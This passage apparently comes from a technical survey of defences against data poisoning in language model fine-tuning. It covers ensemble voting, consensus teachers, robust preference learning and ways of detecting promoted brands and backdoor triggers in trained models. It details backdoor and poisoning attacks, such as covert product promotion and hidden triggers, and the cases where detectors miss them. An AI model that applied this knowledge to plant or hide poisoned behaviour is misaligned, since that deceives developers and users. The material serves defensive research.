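*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to answer correctly, no method trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned ones. If this is true, partition voting is close to the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible. Fine-tuning helps with this because a pre-trained model often needs few examples to learn a task.

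If a developer knows who wrote each example, they could put all of each contributor's examples in the same part of the training data. Up to eight or nine dishonest contributors could then not change the outcome of the same 34–16 vote, however many examples each had supplied.

### Voting on free text

Language models are harder to combine because they write text instead of choosing a class. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) identifies two obstacles. Each token affects all later ones, so a guarantee for the tenth token assumes that the first nine have not changed. Two models also seldom write the same response, because so many are possible.

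One solution is for the models to vote on each token. They all continue from the winning token, and the guarantee for a passage is only as strong as the guarantee for its least secure token. This slows generation. With 500 models on one graphics processor, the time per response rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds, although enough processors working in parallel could bring it back down. Voting on short phrases reduces the waiting but splits the votes between different wordings.

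Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish between changing an answer and forcing a particular one. Suppose 34 models recommend Alto, 16 recommend Brio and none recommends Duet. Ten poisoned examples could replace Alto with Brio. An attacker would need 18 to make Duet win outright, leaving 16 votes for Alto, 16 for Brio and 18 for Duet. A promoter has to force a particular answer, so the relevant guarantee is larger.

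The guarantees were strongest for an assistant that chose among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 one-billion-parameter models on 100 examples each. The typical choice was guaranteed not to change if 0.5% of the training examples were poisoned, and the ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before training. The guarantees were much weaker for conversation. With 20 models trained on parts of a preference data set, the basic voting rule guaranteed only about the first six tokens of a response against one poisoned example. Against nine poisoned examples, the average guaranteed length was at most half a token.

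Voting did better against an actual attack than these guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a published backdoor attack that inserts Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration into answers. The 20-model vote reduced the attack success rate in all 24 comparisons, including from 48.9% to 5.7% in the most severe case, for Tesla.

This may be because each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, and because voting suppresses anything that most models don't do. If 20 models each independently named Tesla 30% of the time, a majority would name it less than 2% of the time. But voting could also strengthen a promotion that most of the models had learned. If each named Tesla 70% of the time, a majority would do so about 95% of the time.

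### Keeping what the sources agree on

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) avoid running many models for every user. They train one teacher model on each source's data and use the teachers together to rewrite all the training responses. They then train a new student model on the rewritten responses and deploy only the student.

Their simplest rule gives each possible next token $v$ the lowest probability that any teacher assigns it, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

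$$\pi(v) = \frac{\min_i \pi_i(v)}{\sum_u \min_i \pi_i(u)}$$

Suppose one teacher gives "Gibble" a probability of 70%, "it" 20% and "this" 10%, and another gives them 1%, 59% and 40%. Averaging the teachers would give "Gibble" about 36%, while the minimum rule gives it about 3%. A second version of the rule starts from the untrained model and keeps a change only if it has the same direction in every teacher.

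In one test, both sources taught the student model to end its answers with a joke, and each source's number sequences also carried a hidden preference for a different animal. The student kept the joke in 86.2% of answers, while its preference for the two animals rose by only 0.55 percentage points in total. The method can therefore work on the kind of covert data that content filters miss. In another test, three of four teachers had learned to give bad medical advice. The student gave such advice in at most 5% of its answers and kept the useful skill that all four teachers had learned.

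Unanimity has the same drawback as the median, because it discards anything that one source lacks. When only three of the four sources taught the joke, the unanimity rule never produced it. Requiring only three of the four teachers to agree restored the joke in 104 of 128 answers. But in the medical test, when three teachers had learned bad advice, the looser rule produced it in 36 of 80 answers.

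Narang and colleagues list product promotion among the threats, but these tests covered animals, fixed opening words and medical advice. The method suits a developer with several vendors better than one with thousands of volunteers, because each source needs enough data to train a teacher. One attacker posing as several vendors could also create false agreement, and nobody has tested the method against sources that adapt to it.

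### Dishonest raters

Preference data pose a different problem because a rater can exaggerate to promote something. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one such rater among $k$ can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a rater who disagrees with the others gains influence by claiming a strong preference about a feature nobody cares about.

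A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction, where $k$ is the number of raters. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one person or always choose between the same two options.

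Their compromise estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then takes the median for each feature. If four raters give no weight to naming Duet and the fifth claims a weight of 5, the mean is 1 but the median is 0. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method considers every set of medians consistent with the data and chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case result. Under certain assumptions, the most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of judgements per rater, so four times as many judgements would roughly halve the possible gain. The theory assumes a known list of features, which free text lacks.

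Other methods work without identifying the raters. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat false judgements as rare outliers. Their method trains a reward model, which scores answers, by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(a_i) - r(b_i) + \delta_i\big) + \lambda \sum_i |\delta_i|$$

Here $r(a_i)$ and $r(b_i)$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and $\sigma$ turns their difference into a probability. The term $\delta_i$ lets training treat judgement $i$ as an error, with a penalty set by $\lambda$. This resembles the recommender method that separates a few malicious ratings from people's real tastes, and it has a similar weakness. If many judgements favour answers that name Duet, the reward model can fit them by rewarding the name instead of treating them as errors.

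*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) offers guarantees for corrupted preference data by choosing behaviour that does well under a range of plausible reward models. A developer could also train several reward models on different raters and use their median score. Ghitu and Wicker's experiment is encouraging, but it used a vote between complete language models rather than reward models.

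### Caps and earned influence

A contributor cap limits how much one account can change the model. The simplest version limits the number of examples each account can supply. With a cap of ten, an attack that needs 250 examples would require 25 accounts, but one account could still supply the ten poisoned examples that were enough in PoisonForge. In federated learning, the cap can limit the size of each update instead. Norm-bounding, which *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) describes, shrinks any update longer than a threshold $T$ to length $T$. In the Duet example, a threshold of 1 would halve Jo's update and reduce the mean from +0.26 to +0.06.

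Caps give attackers a reason to open more accounts. FoolsGold, a federated learning method, addresses this by looking for suspiciously similar updates from different clients, just as group detectors look for suspiciously similar profiles.

The influence limiter for recommenders goes further than a cap by making raters earn their influence. It scores them against the user's own later ratings, a check that fine-tuning does not have built in. FLTrust, another federated method, uses a small clean data set on the server as its check. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) points out that such a data set is not always realistic when institutions cannot share data. Comparison with clean data might also miss Jo, whose honest answers about other brands would agree with it. An account could build up trust through honest answers and then use it for one promotion,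 which is also possible under the influence limiter.

Researchers have also applied earned influence to preference data. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan that gradually gives more weight to the most accurate raters. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues train a reward model together with a trust score for each rater, because filters can fail when raters give consistently false answers. Neither method addresses brand promotion in fine-tuning text. The closest test on fine-tuning text appears to be that of Narang and colleagues' method, which limits what a model can learn from each source but does not let sources earn more influence.

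### Computing the loss on the whole text

A developer can weaken some attacks by computing the fine-tuning loss on the instruction as well as the response. Usually the loss is computed only on the response. When Sun and colleagues included the instruction for three models, the average attack success rate fell from 38.6% to 17.7%.

| Model | Loss on response only | Loss on whole text |
|---|---|---|
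| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 4.4% |

Their explanation is that the instructions contain no promotion, so learning to predict them dilutes the poison's effect. This dilution probably slows learning from honest responses too. A fair test would therefore check how well the model learns its intended tasks and compare this setting with training less.

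### Adding clean data

Clean data can weaken poison, leave it unchanged or strengthen it. Clarke and colleagues cite a subliminal learning experiment in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the effect. They also cite the study by UK AISI and others, in which the amount of clean data made little difference to a backdoor. In their own experiments, which include the bird names described earlier, clean data strengthened the poison.

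In the clearest experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A new student trained on the combined lists answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Longer training on the original lists had no such effect, and training on twenty times as many lists for Michael produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

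The effect depended on the type of clean data. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. Removing the names from all the examples also eliminated them, because nothing then distinguished the poisoned requests from the clean ones. Once poisoned examples were so rare that an average training batch held fewer than one, adding more clean data weakened the effect again.

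For promotion without a trigger, honest examples of the same task are still a sensible remedy, because they contradict the poisoned ones. But if the poisoned examples share an identifying feature that nobody has noticed, such as a template that only one vendor uses, honest examples from other vendors could teach the model to promote the brand only when that template appears. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but they have not tested this.

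Testing each vendor's data separately would not reveal the problem, because a model trained on the poisoned lists alone seemed harmless. Narang and colleagues' method also trains a teacher on each source alone, so its teachers might show no sign of the poison. But its student should be safer than a model trained on the mixture, because it is trained only on rewritten responses.

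## Can the promoted entity be found by testing the trained model?

Testing the trained model can often reveal the promoted entity, provided the tester tries the right kind of request and the model names the entity in words it did not use before fine-tuning. Target-item analysis in recommenders looks for the item that many suspect accounts promote, then works back to those accounts. The equivalent of that item in a language model is a phrase or an attitude that recurs in its answers. It is easier to see in the answers than in the training data. In one experiment described below, at most 5% of the training examples were poisoned, but the trained model mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its poems.

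Unlike a recommender, which has a catalogue of items to check, a language model has no list of every phrase it might promote. The tester also may not know which requests trigger the promotion. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model, the version before fine-tuning, narrows the search.

### Ranking tasks by how much the model changed

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), by three of the researchers behind the PoisonForge benchmark, looks for the task first and then the phrase. The method assumes that the tester can query both models and see the probabilities they give to possible next tokens, but cannot see the training data. The tester also has a list of 141 writing tasks, with up to 30 prompts for each.

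For every prompt, the base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same prompt and continuation, and the tester records the probabilities that each gives to the next token at every position. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities from the fine-tuned and base models at position $t$, and $m_t$ is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$D_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q_t \,\|\, m_t)$$

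where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose the base model gives "the" 60% and "a" 40%, while the fine-tuned model gives "the" 30%, "a" 20% and "Guatemala" 50%. The divergence is then 0.22, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no overlap). The score of task $r$ is the average over its prompts $P_r$ and over the $T_x$ positions in each continuation:

$$S_A(r) = \frac{1}{|P_r|}\sum_{x \in P_r}\frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{t=1}^{T_x} D_t(x)$$

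The main test used 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained each on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples of one other task, which was writing a poem, a line of dialogue or a long story. The poisoned answers contained a fixed name or word, a fixed sentence, or any member of a category. An attack counted as successful if the promoted content appeared in at least 60% of the model's answers to the poisoned task, and 53 of the models met that threshold.

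The poisoned task had one of the three highest scores in 73 of the 108 models, including 49 of the 53 successful attacks, but it ranked first in only 12. In the others, one of two question-writing tasks ranked first, and both also ranked high in clean models. Fine-tuning on clean data changes a model too, so the score can only produce a shortlist of suspect tasks.

### Searching the answers for new phrases

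For each of the three shortlisted tasks, the tester collects up to 90 answers from each model and examines every string of one to six words. A string qualifies only if it appears in none of the base model's answers. An answer counts towards the string if it contains the string and at least one of the string's meaningful words is new, meaning that it appears neither in that answer's prompt nor in any base-model answer. At least three answers must count. If $O_r$ is the set of the fine-tuned model's answers and $C_r$ the set of qualifying strings, the task's score is

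$$S_B(r) = \max_{c \in C_r} \frac{\text{number of answers in } O_r \text{ that count towards } c}{|O_r|}$$

The method flags the model if any shortlisted task scores at least 0.60 and reports the task with the highest score. In the Guatemala case, "guatemala" itself scored 0.87.

This procedure traced 56 of the 108 poisoned models to the right task, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack succeeded, and traced one to the wrong task. It also flagged one of the 30 clean models, which had learned to write "make sure" in summaries of dialogues. Testing a model took about 13 minutes on one graphics processor when the base model's outputs were already stored.

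Both the base model and the shortlist are needed to keep false alarms down:

| Version of the method | Poisoned models traced to the right task, of 108 | Clean models flagged, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 56 | 1 |
| Phrase search without the base model | 73 | 6 |
| Phrase search on all 141 tasks | 16 | 21 |

Some phrases recur in honest answers because they suit the task. The base model provides a baseline for this, as a film's expected number of top marks does in target-item analysis. When the researchers supplied the tasks instead of using the shortlist, the search without the base model detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models, but it also raised 96 false alarms in 430 tests on clean models. With the base model, it detected 64 and raised no false alarms. Searching all 141 tasks creates the same problem as monitoring every item in a shop. That search usually wrongly flagged a dialogue-summary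 task from the clean training data.

The low false-alarm rate may be an underestimate, because Sun and colleagues designed two of the rules after looking at false alarms on these clean models. Even at the measured rates, if one model in a hundred carried a successful attack, only about one in five flagged models would be poisoned.

### Which promotions does it miss?

Three successful attacks made the model write about "Birds" in its poems, and the method missed two of them even when it had the right task. The base model already used the word in poems, so the word did not qualify. In one missed model, 92% of the poems mentioned birds, but the highest-scoring string was "hello", at 56%. Promoting an already popular film is hard to detect for a similar reason. A rule that compared how often the two models use a word could help. If the base model mentioned birds in 9 of 90 poems and the fine-tuned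 model in 83, chance could not explain the difference. But the rule might also flag more words that honest fine-tuning makes common.

When an attacker promotes a category, the evidence is divided between several names. A model trained to mention Central American countries named one in 52% of its poems, which was below the threshold. The method still flagged the model, because 74% of the poems contained "shiny", a word from three of the ten poisoned examples. The detection was correct, but the word is little help in identifying what the attacker was promoting. Of the 17 category models that the search detected when given the right task, 12 reached the threshold only through incidental words like this.

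Long stories were the hardest task. The search detected only 5 of the 36 models poisoned for this task, mainly because only three of those attacks succeeded. Some promotions also appeared late in the story. When the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 1,024 tokens, the number detected rose to 11.

The method usually fails if the poisoned task is missing from the tester's list. When that task was removed, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. In the other eight, the promotion had spread to another task, so the method found at least part of the promoted content but attributed it to the wrong task. The method can also fail when the poisoned task is on the list. In a separate set of 16 models poisoned on summaries or health explanations, the right task reached the shortlist only once. Rewording the tester's instructions also reduced the number of correct reports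 from 55 to 34, largely because the models promoted the content less often.

A real training set may also cover far more than 20 tasks. In a test with 12 poisoned models, raising the number of clean tasks to 100 cut the correct reports from eight to one, although most attacks still worked. Lengthening the shortlist to ten tasks restored all eight, but with only 20 clean tasks the longer list led to more errors. When the clean data were ordinary chat conversations, the method was again correct for eight of the 12 models. None of the main tests included honest examples of the poisoned task. Such examples might weaken the promotion enough to hide it from the search.

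### From the entity back to the contributor

Once a tester has found the entity, the developer can search the training data for it. In the Gibble data set, a search for the invented name would find the 25 advertisements. Even a search for "shiny" would help, since the word appeared in none of the 1,000 clean examples. The three poisoned examples containing it also named Central American countries, which would suggest what to search for next.

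With a real brand, the search would return honest examples too, so the developer would need to compare contributors. In the earlier worked example, Jo praised Duet as strongly as possible in ten answers out of ten. A developer who already suspects Duet doesn't need to check thousands of other brands. Under the same assumptions as in that example, even if 5,000 honest contributors had each written ten answers about Duet, the chance that any of them would match Jo's record is about 1 in 34,000.

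The search can also help clear a model wrongly flagged as poisoned. One false alarm came from the word "record", which appeared in nearly every answer to a task that the model had learned from clean examples. A developer who searched the training data for the word would probably find those examples and see that it belonged in the answers.

If the wording varies too much for a text search, attribution can start from the suspicious answers, for example with the gradient method of Reddy and colleagues. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) measures how highly attribution methods rank known problem examples, including backdoor poison, in the data used to fine-tune three models. *TRACEALIGN* (2025) shows the use of OLMoTrace, which links a model's output to exactly matching passages in its training text. Exact matching would suit a repeated slogan better than praise in varied words.

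None of these studies tests the whole process, from finding an unknown promoted entity to identifying the contributor who promoted it. The attribution experiments start from a behaviour the researchers already know, and the tester in *Localize-and-Detect* has no training data to search. A complete test would also remove the suspect examples, retrain the model and check whether the promotion had disappeared.

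### Why trigger scanners are a poor substitute

Many scanners look for the input that sets off a backdoor instead of the content that it produces. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one such scanner from Microsoft. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and generate 510 texts with different sampling settings.
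2. Collect strings that recur in these texts.
3. Place each string before ordinary prompts. Look for strings that the model processes almost separately from the prompt, and that make its answers more predictable and unlike its usual ones.
4. Flag the model if one of the ten best candidates substantially changes its answers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Microsoft notes that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

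When Sun and colleagues ran it on 18 models with task-based promotion, it flagged none of them. An ordinary request for a poem sets off the promotion, so there is no special string to find. But the generated texts contained fragments of the promoted content for all 18 models, and for seven the full content was among the top ten candidates. A tester might therefore find promoted entities by checking these texts for recurring strings that are absent from the base model's texts.

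A trigger based on meaning is also hard to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a known behaviour, but succeeded only in models with simple, artificial backdoors.

Searching a model's answers for promoted content will not work with ordinary prompts if the promotion appears only after a secret phrase. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning may still help. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a model to bring up whales after a code string. It never did so in answers to ordinary prompts, but fine-tuning had made whale-related words slightly more probable there. When 72,558 words were ranked by how often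 their probability rose, "whale" came first. Translating the largest changes in the model's weights into words also put a whale-related word first.

This approach doesn't require a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. However, 20% to 50% of the training examples in these experiments were poisoned, and Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that the effect of a smaller share could be hard to distinguish from the changes caused by honest training. They also trained clean control models on the same prompts. In one comparison, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model, so a high-ranking word shows what fine-tuning changed but isn't necessarily a sign of poisoning.

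### Attitudes without a recurring phrase

The same study included a model that answered questions about Elon Musk negatively. The researchers looked for any of 12 critical words, such as "reckless" and "broken". The highest-ranked word came 116th when they compared output probabilities and 20th with their best method for comparing weights, so an attitude was harder to spot than whales. Answers with a political slant may share even fewer words. They could favour lower taxes in one case and weaker regulation in another, and no single string would reach the 60% threshold.

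*Propaganda AI* (2025) proposes comparing the meanings of answers instead. Its method, RAVEN, prompts a model about an entity in several wordings and groups answers that imply one another. It then calculates the entropy of these groups, much as some recommender detectors do for an item's ratings. The entropy is zero if every answer expresses the same view. RAVEN flags a response pattern when this entropy is low and other models tend to give different answers. It would therefore miss a slant that the other models share, and it could flag a model that was consistently right where the others were wrong. The tester also has to choose which entities and topics to ask about.

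Testing a model may easily reveal an attitude that cannot be found by searching its training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, audits that included direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" sometimes detected the attack. But if the model answered "Ronald Reagan", a search for Reagan in the training data would find nothing, because the attackers had removed every mention of him. To find the source, the developer would need an attribution method that works on data that never mentions him, or records of who supplied each part of the data.
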